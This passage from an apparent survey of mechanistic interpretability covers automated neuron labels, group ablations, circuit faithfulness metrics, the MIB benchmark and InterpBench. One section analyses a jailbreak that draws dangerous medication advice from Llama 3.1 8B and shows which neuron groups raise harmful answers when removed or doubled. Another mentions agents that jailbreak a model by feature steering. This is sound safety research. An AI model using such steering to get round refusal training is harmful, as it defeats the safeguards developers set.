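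These descriptions could still get high scores because of how the original method sampled text. It used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, this happens about 0.5% of the time.

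Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons with the right effects. For example, they patched neurons from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer "2001". Except on numbers, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about the same effect as randomly chosen ones.

Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences had much larger effects, which suggests that the descriptions had missed relevant neurons. But even these neurons had to be changed in large groups, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. Their results concern GPT-4's descriptions of an old model. Newer pipelines may do better, but their scores for predicting activations wouldn't show whether they do.

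### Switching off the groups in the Dallas question

Arora and colleagues tested ADAG's groups on the Dallas question by setting all the neurons in one group to zero and recording the model's next-token probabilities.

| Group removed | Probability of "Austin" | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | |
| Capital city first token | 0.2% or less | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
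| Capital city initiation | 87.9% | Texas 9.3% |
| not[southern capitals] | 98.4% | Texas 1.2% |
| Each of 21 others | 94.1–96.9% | |

The two largest effects fit the labels well. After removal of the "capital city first token" group, the model gives the right state's name instead of its capital. After removal of the "Dallas Texas" group, it still tends to name capitals, such as Atlanta, but is less certain about the state. These results support the view that the model takes two steps, because each removal disrupts a different one. They don't show that the model represents Texas separately from Dallas, since one group covers both.

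Removing a group usually had little effect, as one would often expect from its label. For example, a group labeled "Hawaii Hilo" shouldn't matter to a question about Dallas. Removing "state capitals broad" still left "Austin" at 94.9%, which is harder to explain. The label may overstate what the group does, or other neurons may compensate for its loss.

Patel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B with groups of transcoder features. Removing the group for the intermediate state or country lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling the group's activity raised that probability, including on questions the model had answered incorrectly.

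### Where the labels fail

Arora and colleagues call their labels for the Dallas question accurate, which seems fair for the groups with large effects. But in their appendix, several steering results for other questions fit the labels poorly.

In the question about Georgia, the model usually preferred "Georgia" to "Atlanta". Removing the group labeled "state name bias" reversed this, as the label suggests. Removing "not[direct capital answers]" should have made "Atlanta" more likely, but it left "Atlanta" at 15.9%, whereas more than half of the removals left it above 30%. That group also suppresses state names, which is in its full description but not its short label, so removing it mainly helped "Georgia".

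When Llama added 18 and 24, a group labeled "first operand echo" made the model less likely to repeat the first number, although the label suggests the opposite. Removing the group raised the probability of "18" to 24.4%, compared with about 7–8% for most other removals, and doubling the group cut it to 0.3%. The model still answered 42 when the researchers removed or doubled any one of the groups.

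Another label was too narrow. In Qwen3-32B, removing the neuron group labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. In their text, Arora and colleagues describe the group as a broad one for capitals, which fits this result much better than the label.

### The harmful-advice case

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to investigate a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In this jailbreak, a user in a hurry gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. Other researchers had written 150 variants of the prompt, whose rates of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%. ADAG traced the first token of the response to every variant and formed 20 neuron groups.

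The researchers then took the original prompt and either removed each group or doubled its activity. They sampled 50 responses for each setting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each was harmful and whether it was coherent. Without steering, 28% were harmful and 5% were incoherent. The table shows the correlation between a group's attribution and the rate of harmful answers across the variants.

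| Group | Correlation with harm | Harmful if removed | Harmful if doubled | Incoherent if removed, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% | 21%, 7% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% | 7%, 13% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% | 0%, 9% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% | 0%, 16% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% | 12%, 10% |

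Removing the "pills safety redirect" group makes harmful answers much more common, as its label suggests. The "ridiculous-to-introductory" group responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, and changing its activity moves the rate of harmful answers in the direction its correlation implies. Its label doesn't mention harm, so this result supports the correlation more than the label.

The other three labels are more troubling. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard, and the group contributes more on variants that produce fewer harmful answers. Removing a safeguard should increase harm, but removing this group eliminated harmful answers. "Unsafe pill advice framing" has the opposite problem, because removing that group doubled the rate of harmful answers. Arora and colleagues don't discuss either mismatch. They do note that "urgent medication reminders", which they call "medical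 pronouns" in their text, acts mainly at the last token before the response and seems to be responsible for following instructions in general.

The same explanation might apply to "medication safety deflection". If the model can't address a request without these neurons, removing them would prevent helpful advice as well as harmful advice. The responses stayed coherent, but the coherence test checked only whether the text was readable English, so a readable answer that didn't address the question would count as both coherent and harmless.

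Chance can't explain the fall to 0%. If the true rate were still 28%, the probability of getting no harmful answers in 50 samples would be less than one in ten million. But the rise to 38% when the group was doubled is only about one standard error, so it may well be noise.

The correlation and the steering test also measure different things. The correlation compares different wordings, while steering changes one group within a single wording. Suppose the tendency to give a harmful answer is

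h = g − 2c

where g is the group's activity and c is the activity of other neurons that cause refusals. One wording gives g = 1 and c = 0, so h = 1. A wording with more medical terms gives g = 2 and c = 1, so h = 0. Across the two wordings, harm falls as g rises. Yet setting g to 0 lowers h in both cases, from 1 to 0 and from 0 to −2. The group contributes to harmful answers but tends to be active alongside neurons that prevent them.

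ADAG's labels describe effects on the first token of the response, but the researchers steered the neurons at every token, including those the model generated. A group could promote a cautious opening and still help produce the advice that follows.

Doubling raised the rate of harmful answers for 17 of the 20 groups, and removal raised it for 13. Both treatments raised it for 10 groups. If a group simply promotes or prevents harm, removing and doubling it should have opposite effects. Perhaps almost any disturbance makes this model somewhat less careful, in which case many of the smaller changes are weak evidence of what the groups do.

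### Agents that question the graph

Another approach is to have AI agents explore the graph. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents that takes a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and follows connections through the graph to answer it. The agents get written instructions and suitable tools for each kind of task, including a tool for steering features, and need no extra training.

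Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: finding spurious features in the circuits behind probes, discovering the secret words of "taboo" models, and jailbreaking a model by steering its features. Researchers have fine-tuned the taboo models to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tests a different interpretability agent on 20 taboo versions of Gemma 2 9B, with secrets such as "moon", "salt" and "ship".

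On all three tasks, the system did about as well as or better than methods that were designed for the task and did not use the attribution graph. The secret words and the jailbreaks are good tests because success doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds plausible. But doing as well as a different method doesn't show that the graph helped. The most informative comparison would be with the same agents without access to the graph.

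An agent's findings can also depend on its instructions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes agents that examined features of a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data also had a chest drain, so the model could learn to detect the drain instead. The agents saw the five images that activated each feature most. One agent, whose instructions mentioned the drains, flagged 24 features. Another, told only to look for spurious cues, flagged 38, including 18 of those 24.

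Patel and colleagues use automation more cautiously, to choose which graphs people should review. A language model rated 1,000 annotated graphs, and the researchers reviewed ten of them and found two that seemed interesting. In one, the model being analyzed predicted "Fork" after a sentence about a highway that follows "the North". Several groups related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write about the Flathead River. Patel and colleagues suggest that it had planned to do so. A steering experiment could test this by suppressing the river groups and checking whether "Fork" becomes less likely.

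### Controls for a steering test

As Birardi and Paulo point out, researchers often don't check automatic labels by intervening at all. When they do, four controls would make the results much more informative:

- *Random groups of equal size.* Steering in a random direction can have a large effect. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models*, researchers measured how often a model changed its answer after a user challenged it. Steering in the chosen direction could bring this down to 0%, but a random direction also lowered it to 43%. Random neurons can be too easy a comparison, however, because most neurons have little effect on any given prompt. In *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post, steering 100 selected neurons shifted a logit by 11.06 and steering random ones shifted it by 0.05. A harder test would draw the random groups from the same circuit and match their total attribution.
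- *Several strengths.* With only two settings, it is difficult to distinguish a real trend from general disruption. A steady change as the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 would be better evidence. Very large multipliers are less informative, because they produce activations the model never normally has.
- *Coherence checks.* Removing "pills safety redirect" made 88% of responses harmful but also made 21% incoherent. At least 67% must have been both harmful and coherent, so the main result survives. The check should also cover whether the response addresses the request, since a model that ignores every question will never give harmful advice.
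- *Predictions fixed beforehand.* A researcher who sees the results first can usually find a way to reconcile them with the label. It is better to write down which outputs should become more likely, which less likely and which should stay the same. Someone who has seen only the label could make these predictions, and the researcher could check whether they fit better than predictions from another group's label.

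*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study in which Hanna and Ameisen asked whether language models plan rhymes. They required that the features represent the rhyming word before the model writes it and causally affect whether the model writes it.

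## Faithfulness and necessity: how a whole circuit is tested

After a search algorithm returns a set of heads, neurons or edges, researchers have to check whether the set as a whole does what they claim. They usually run two tests. In the first, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives, and in the second, they ablate the circuit itself and measure how much disappears.

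### The two ratios

Let m be the metric, usually the average logit difference. Its value is m(full) for the intact model, m(empty) when every part is ablated, and m(C) when only the circuit is left intact. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use a common definition:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Suppose m(full) is 4, m(empty) is −2 and m(C) is 3. Faithfulness is then (3 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.83. m(empty) can be negative because researchers often ablate with activations from a prompt that has a different answer, and a fully patched model gives that answer. Some studies instead divide m(C) by m(full), which would give 0.75 here. Wang and colleagues used this simpler ratio when they reported 87% for their circuit in GPT-2 small.

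For the removal test, let m(rest) be the metric when the circuit is ablated and everything else runs:

completeness = (m(rest) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

necessity = 1 − completeness

If m(rest) is 0, completeness is 0.33 and necessity is 0.67. Necessity in this form is the same quantity as kill in the discussion of backups. The word "completeness" is misleading, because Arora and colleagues, among others, define it as above, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. A reader could mistake a score of 0.05 for a terrible result when it is an excellent one.

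Li and Subramani measure necessity differently, to allow for the fact that removing any large set of parts does some damage. They also ablate a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of parts of each type, and calculate

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

For example, accuracies of 80%, 35% and 90% give a necessity of 0.5. In the experiments, circuits for Boolean logic used much the same components from one prompt to the next but had low necessity, so parts that recur across prompts may contribute little.

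A circuit can also score at opposite extremes on faithfulness and necessity. In the network that outputs the larger of two identical units, a circuit containing only unit a has a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity of 0, because unit b still produces the same output when a is removed. The same circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and a necessity of 1 in the network that outputs the smaller of the two.

### Scores above 1, and averages that hide failures

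Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it isn't a percentage. It rises above 1 when the ablation removes parts that were pushing the model's output away from the right answer. If the circuit in the example above left out such parts and reached a logit difference of 6, its faithfulness would be (6 + 2)/6, or 1.33. Its logit difference would be larger than the full model's, so it would be a worse description of the model than a circuit that scores 1.

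A score close to 1 can also be an average of very different results. If a circuit scores 1.8 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest, its average is 1, even though it doesn't match the model on any prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores for Wang and colleagues' circuit varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were tens of thousands of percent.

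Such outliers probably come from prompts on which the model itself barely prefers one name. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but dividing on each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided on each prompt before averaging. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

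### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into a faithfulness test, such as whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges, what value to insert, and whether to ablate at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

They then retested the circuit that had scored 87%. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads by replacing them with averages, and had distinguished between token positions. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, while ablating at every token position lowered it. Depending on the combination of choices, the circuit could score above 100% or below 0%. Ablating separate edges at specific positions, which best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%. Using more prompts to calculate the averages also raised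 the score.

The inserted value also matters in a task where the model has to say whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced every activation with its average, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about a player of another sport, it was never right, because those activations carried a wrong answer. A circuit tested the second way has to overcome that wrong answer as well as supply the right one.

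*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software package for circuit discovery, warns that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search algorithms. Since each research group's code has its own built-in ablation method, scores from different papers are generally not comparable.

Even within a single study, faithfulness can favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on two measures. Faithfulness was measured by how close each circuit's probabilities were to the model's. The second measure was how often each circuit gave the model's own answer on new prompts or, on the greater-than task, a correct answer. For circuits found by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a mask-learning method, the more faithful circuit did worse on the second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

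Geng and colleagues edited published circuits to make alternatives of the same size. On the greater-than task, the worse of two alternatives scored as more faithful 4.4% of the time when they replaced activations with those from other prompts, and 53.4% of the time when they replaced activations with zeros. In those zero-ablation errors, the circuit that scored as more faithful answered correctly about 26 percentage points less often than the other.

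They attribute part of this to the altered inputs that the circuit receives during the test, since a circuit may score well because it works with the replacement values. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of the 100 persistent errors they selected. But the second measurement also ablates everything outside the circuit, always with activations from other prompts. The comparison therefore shows that two reasonable versions of the test often disagree, but not which circuit the intact model relies on.

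### Testing the claim as a statistical hypothesis

A faithfulness score of 0.87 leaves open whether that is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace the score with three tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

- *Equivalence.* On a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the model is to outperform the circuit.
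- *Independence.* Once the circuit is ablated, what remains should have lost all information about the task. Its scores across prompts should then be statistically unrelated to the intact model's.
- *Minimality.* Every edge should matter. To decide what counts as mattering, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much its performance changes when they remove an edge from one of these. An edge of the circuit is superfluous if removing it has no more effect than that.

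They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, and the other four from trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
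| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four circuits from trained models passed all three tests, and two of the best-known circuits passed none. The tests are very demanding, though. A circuit that reproduced 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because the model would always do slightly better. Passing a test also means only that the researchers found no significant fault, so a circuit is more likely to fail as they test it on more prompts.

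Shi and colleagues also compared the published circuits with random ones and found them far from arbitrary. The failures suggest that the published circuits are rough approximations with some unnecessary parts. In two of them, removing 20% of the edges made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

### A benchmark for search algorithms

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods under the same conditions. One of its two tracks ranks algorithms that search for circuits. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it can do. Every prompt has a fixed counterpart that supplies the activations for ablation,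 and the final test prompts are private.

Since faithfulness depends on a circuit's size, an entrant supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and summarises the curve in two ways:

- The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The *integrated circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

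They differ in how they treat overshoot, meaning faithfulness above 1. The table gives three invented methods, each with one level of faithfulness for circuits containing up to 50% of the edges and another for larger circuits.

| Faithfulness up to 50% | Faithfulness above 50% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

CMD penalizes an error of 0.5 equally in either direction, whereas CPR ranks the method that overshoots above the one that matches the model exactly. Mueller and colleagues consider CPR suitable for finding parts that help with a task, and CMD suitable for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance. CMD is therefore the better metric for a causal account of a prediction.

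Among the methods Mueller and colleagues tested themselves, EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. Patching every edge individually measures each edge's effect exactly, but it did not always do best. On the indirect object task, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen. They suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because the method is slow, or that the effects of individual edges may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

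*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later workshop competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One of the most successful averaged the scores of three versions of EAP with those of Edge Pruning. Another kept only edges whose scores had a consistent sign when the researchers resampled the training prompts. It also controlled the mix of helpful and harmful edges. Each cell below gives CMD, then CPR, on the private test prompts.

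| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03, 1.20 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| Averaged scores | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |
| Consistent signs | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |

The two numbers in a cell can't always describe the same circuits. If average faithfulness (CPR) is 2.43, the average distance of faithfulness from 1 (CMD) must be at least 1.43, not 0.03. Presumably the entrants ranked edges by signed scores for CPR and by absolute values for CMD, so a method's two results may come from different circuits in the same model.

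The CMD scores for indirect objects leave little room for improvement, but some other tasks remain difficult. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the consistent-sign method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP and 0.74 for random edges.

Matryoshka Attribution, the trained method that JuntaLearner was compared with earlier, topped the official leaderboard in September 2026. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 for the method and 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns to rank the model's parts by repeatedly choosing a random circuit size, softly ablating the parts that rank too low for that size, and adjusting the ranking to increase the logit difference, an objective that does not discourage overshoot.

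Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a large overshoot at one circuit size can offset failures at others. The area also uses a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits containing more than half of the model account for half of the score. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it. The researchers propose an alternative measure that counts how often the circuit gives the right answer the higher logit and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, their method either beat integrated gradients or came close behind it.

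Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits with JuntaLearner's on MIB's public test prompts, using whole components instead of edges. They added up 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task, for a maximum of 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0. Matryoshka Attribution led on CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but its faithfulness also rose earlier as circuits grew, and it stayed ahead on a summary that caps scores at 1 and favours small circuits. Matryoshka Attribution, the current leader, is therefore good at finding parts that promote the right answer, but its circuits imitate the models poorly.

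### Networks whose circuits are already known

A circuit can match the model's output without being the one the model uses. To check for this, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. The tool Tracr provides such networks by compiling short programs into transformer weights.

Even for compiled networks, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. One compiled program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries only the position of each token, which is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. The circuit therefore needs this connection when researchers ablate with zeros, but not when they ablate with corrupted activations. ACDC scored poorly with corrupted activations because Conmy and colleagues had judged its results against the circuit needed for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that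 matched the ablation, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits of both compiled networks perfectly.

Compiled networks are poor stand-ins for trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to particular parts of the network and then trained it with three objectives:

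1. *Get the right answer.* The network's output should be correct when nobody intervenes.
2. *Respond to swaps as the program does.* The training procedure replaces the activations of an assigned part with their values on another input, and makes the same replacement in the program. The two outputs should match. This replacement is called an interchange intervention.
3. *Ignore swaps elsewhere.* Replacing the activations of an unassigned part should not change the output.

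Without the third objective, parts outside the intended circuit often performed part of the computation. The main networks, which were trained with this objective, matched the program on every validation test.

These networks look more natural than compiled ones because their weights are distributed much more like those of networks trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on 11 tasks and ablated the parts it rejected. The effects on accuracy in ordinary networks correlated more closely with those in the semi-synthetic networks than with those in the compiled ones. But each network performs only one task, so it has too few features to require superposition and does not need to share parts between tasks as a language model does.

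On 16 of these networks, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns masks for whole components. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly.

MIB includes a similar network for a simplified indirect object task and scores each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. Guessing should give about 0.5. Plain EAP scored 0.73 and the usual form of EAP-IG scored 0.71, although EAP-IG was the better method on the language models. Patching every edge individually scored 0.28, which is worse than guessing. These results come from one small network, but they are a reason to doubt that the most faithful circuits are always the most accurate.

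Geng and colleagues found more direct evidence in InterpBench. For one of its networks, they compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. In 71.7% of these comparisons, faithfulness measured with zero ablation was higher for the circuit that gave the model's answer less often. In these cases, the higher-scoring circuit gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. When activations from other prompts were used instead of zeros, the error rate for the same network was 1.1%.

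### Which algorithm the circuit runs

Even when a search has found the right edges, researchers know only where the computation takes place, not what it is. The 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues measured is evidence that their 26 heads matter. Their claim that the heads work by detecting a repeated name rests on other evidence, such as attention patterns and the effect of mentioning "Mary" twice. Faithfulness also can't show that a circuit contains only one algorithm, since Rai and colleagues found circuits that combined the mechanisms for two different tasks and were faithful to both.

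Most automation has gone into finding circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that people still write most of the explanations, and that existing benchmarks hardly test them. It proposes a benchmark for AI agents that explain circuits, built on InterpBench because the correct explanations are known there.

Causal scrubbing, developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tests an explanation by replacing activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. If a unit is supposed to detect whether a number is even, for example, its activation on 8 should work just as well on 14. If this swap changes the output, the unit must carry other information that affects it. The full method applies such swaps inside and outside the circuit, and treats every path from input to output separately.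 The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider the method often impractical.

Causal abstraction uses swaps that should change the output in a specific way. Researchers write down a simple program that they think the network implements, match each of its variables to some part of the network's activations, and carry out interchange interventions on both. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one:

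1. On 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. On 30 + 47, the last digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
3. Run the program on 17 + 25, but set the carry to 0. The program now gives 32.
4. Run the language model on 17 + 25, but replace the activations matched to the carry with their values on 30 + 47. If these activations really represent the carry, the model should also answer 32.

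The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such pairs on which the program and the model give the same output. Predicting "32" is much more specific than claiming that the behaviour survives, because "32" is the wrong answer and few other explanations would predict it.

MIB's other track uses this test to compare ways of finding a variable in a model's activations. On ARC's easier questions, Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that a model computes the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that represent the position. At the best layer, these directions reached 88% accuracy in Gemma and 84% in Llama, which strongly supports the hypothesis. For the carry in addition, the best results were only 44% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. The models may represent the carry in a form that the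 search missed, or they may not add by carrying.

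## Whether one circuit describes one task

Researchers usually search for one circuit per task, such as two-digit addition, and treat it as the way the model does that task. This assumes the model relies on mostly the same parts for every prompt, and that those parts are specific to addition. A circuit can be faithful and necessary even if both assumptions are false. Li and Subramani therefore propose two further tests. A circuit is *consistent* if the same parts recur across a task's examples, and *specific* if removing it harms its own task more than other tasks.

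Suppose a network can answer ten addition prompts and ten spelling prompts. On every prompt it uses a unit g, which passes the result to the output, plus four units it uses on no other prompt. The addition circuit consists of g and the 40 units specific to the addition prompts. It is perfectly faithful, because it can answer all ten addition prompts by itself, and perfectly necessary, because the network can't answer any of them without it. But any two addition prompts share only one of their five units, g. Removing the circuit also makes spelling impossible, because spelling needs g too.

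### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani measured both properties in Qwen3-4B and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC science questions. The main experiments worked as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, score every unit with EAP-IG or RelP. The top 10% are that prompt's circuit.
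2. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits.
3. *Reuse* is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
4. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts, with a matched random set of units as the control.
5. The *specificity gap* is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

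In the toy network, reuse is 20% because only g appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. The specificity gap is 0 because removing g ruins both tasks. The table gives the results for real models. Reuse is the median over models and tasks, the other rows are averages, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
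| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits were consistent but not specific, since removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of the neurons in one prompt's circuit recurred in most other prompts' circuits. Mean ablation gave the same pattern. RelP's component circuits also had low necessity, meaning that removing random sets of components did nearly as much damage as removing the circuits.

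In the Gemma models, the choice of units explains much of the result for components. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, so each prompt's circuit contains 24. With EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of those. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so the circuits for two prompts, or two tasks, could hardly differ. Removing most of the MLP blocks would also probably ruin performance on every task, so any gap would be small. However, the Llama and Qwen circuits contained more attention heads than MLP blocks, and their gaps were also close to zero.

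Li and Subramani also tested whether the components in one task's circuit but not another's mattered mainly to that task. Removing these components usually harmed other tasks at least as much. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost only 25%.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads placed 76% of its attention on the marker that opens every text. Another placed 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in indirect object sentences, so it seems to pick out relevant words whatever the task.

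Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do general work that every task needs, such as retrieving stored knowledge. A block also contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block while using different neurons in it. Li and Subramani add that sharing may be a real property of the models rather than a fault in the method, since reusing the same operations in new contexts could help a model generalise.

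### What recurs, and what solves the task

The 3.9% figure makes neuron circuits look less consistent than they are. Each prompt's circuit in Gemma-2-2B contained about 24,000 neurons, because the researchers kept the top 10% whether or not the task required them. On average, 2,242 neurons recurred in at least half of a task's prompts, more than ten times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. Still, neurons recurred far less often than components did at every circuit size that Li and Subramani tried.

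Some of this variation is to be expected, since two science questions may require entirely different facts and therefore different neurons. People group these prompts as "science questions", but the model may not have one procedure for answering all of them.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiments in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features and found that feature circuits were no more task-specific than neuron circuits. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was higher for features, at 17.3% compared with 9.4% for neurons, but most of the difference came from addition. Feature circuits had the advantage of being about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits.

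In the indirect object task, the features that recur across prompts may not be the ones that produce the answer. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing each prompt's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Their conclusion is plausible, but the prompt-specific sets were at least four times as large as the shared set, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

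### A faithful circuit for two tasks at once

Rai and colleagues tested the idea of one circuit per task by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and should answer "key" when asked what is in box D. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the edges, and then measured each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from both tasks.

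| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, so the model seems to do the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixed prompts is at least as faithful as the separate ones. A researcher who had only this circuit could easily conclude that the model has a single mechanism for both tasks.

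The edges of the mixed circuit point to a different explanation, which is that the search had mostly joined two circuits together. Of these edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. A circuit large enough to contain both mechanisms can be faithful to both tasks, so a high faithfulness score is no evidence that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues found the same thing with other pairs of tasks, other models and other attribution methods.

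These results don't necessarily conflict with Li and Subramani's finding that component circuits aren't specific, because the two studies used different tests. Li and Subramani removed one task's circuit and tested whether the rest of the model could still do another task, while Rai and colleagues tested whether the circuit alone could do the other task. In the toy network, removing the addition circuit makes spelling impossible, even though the addition circuit can't spell by itself. Rai and colleagues' circuits were also made of edges, so two tasks could depend on the same components but connect them differently.

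### Variants of one task

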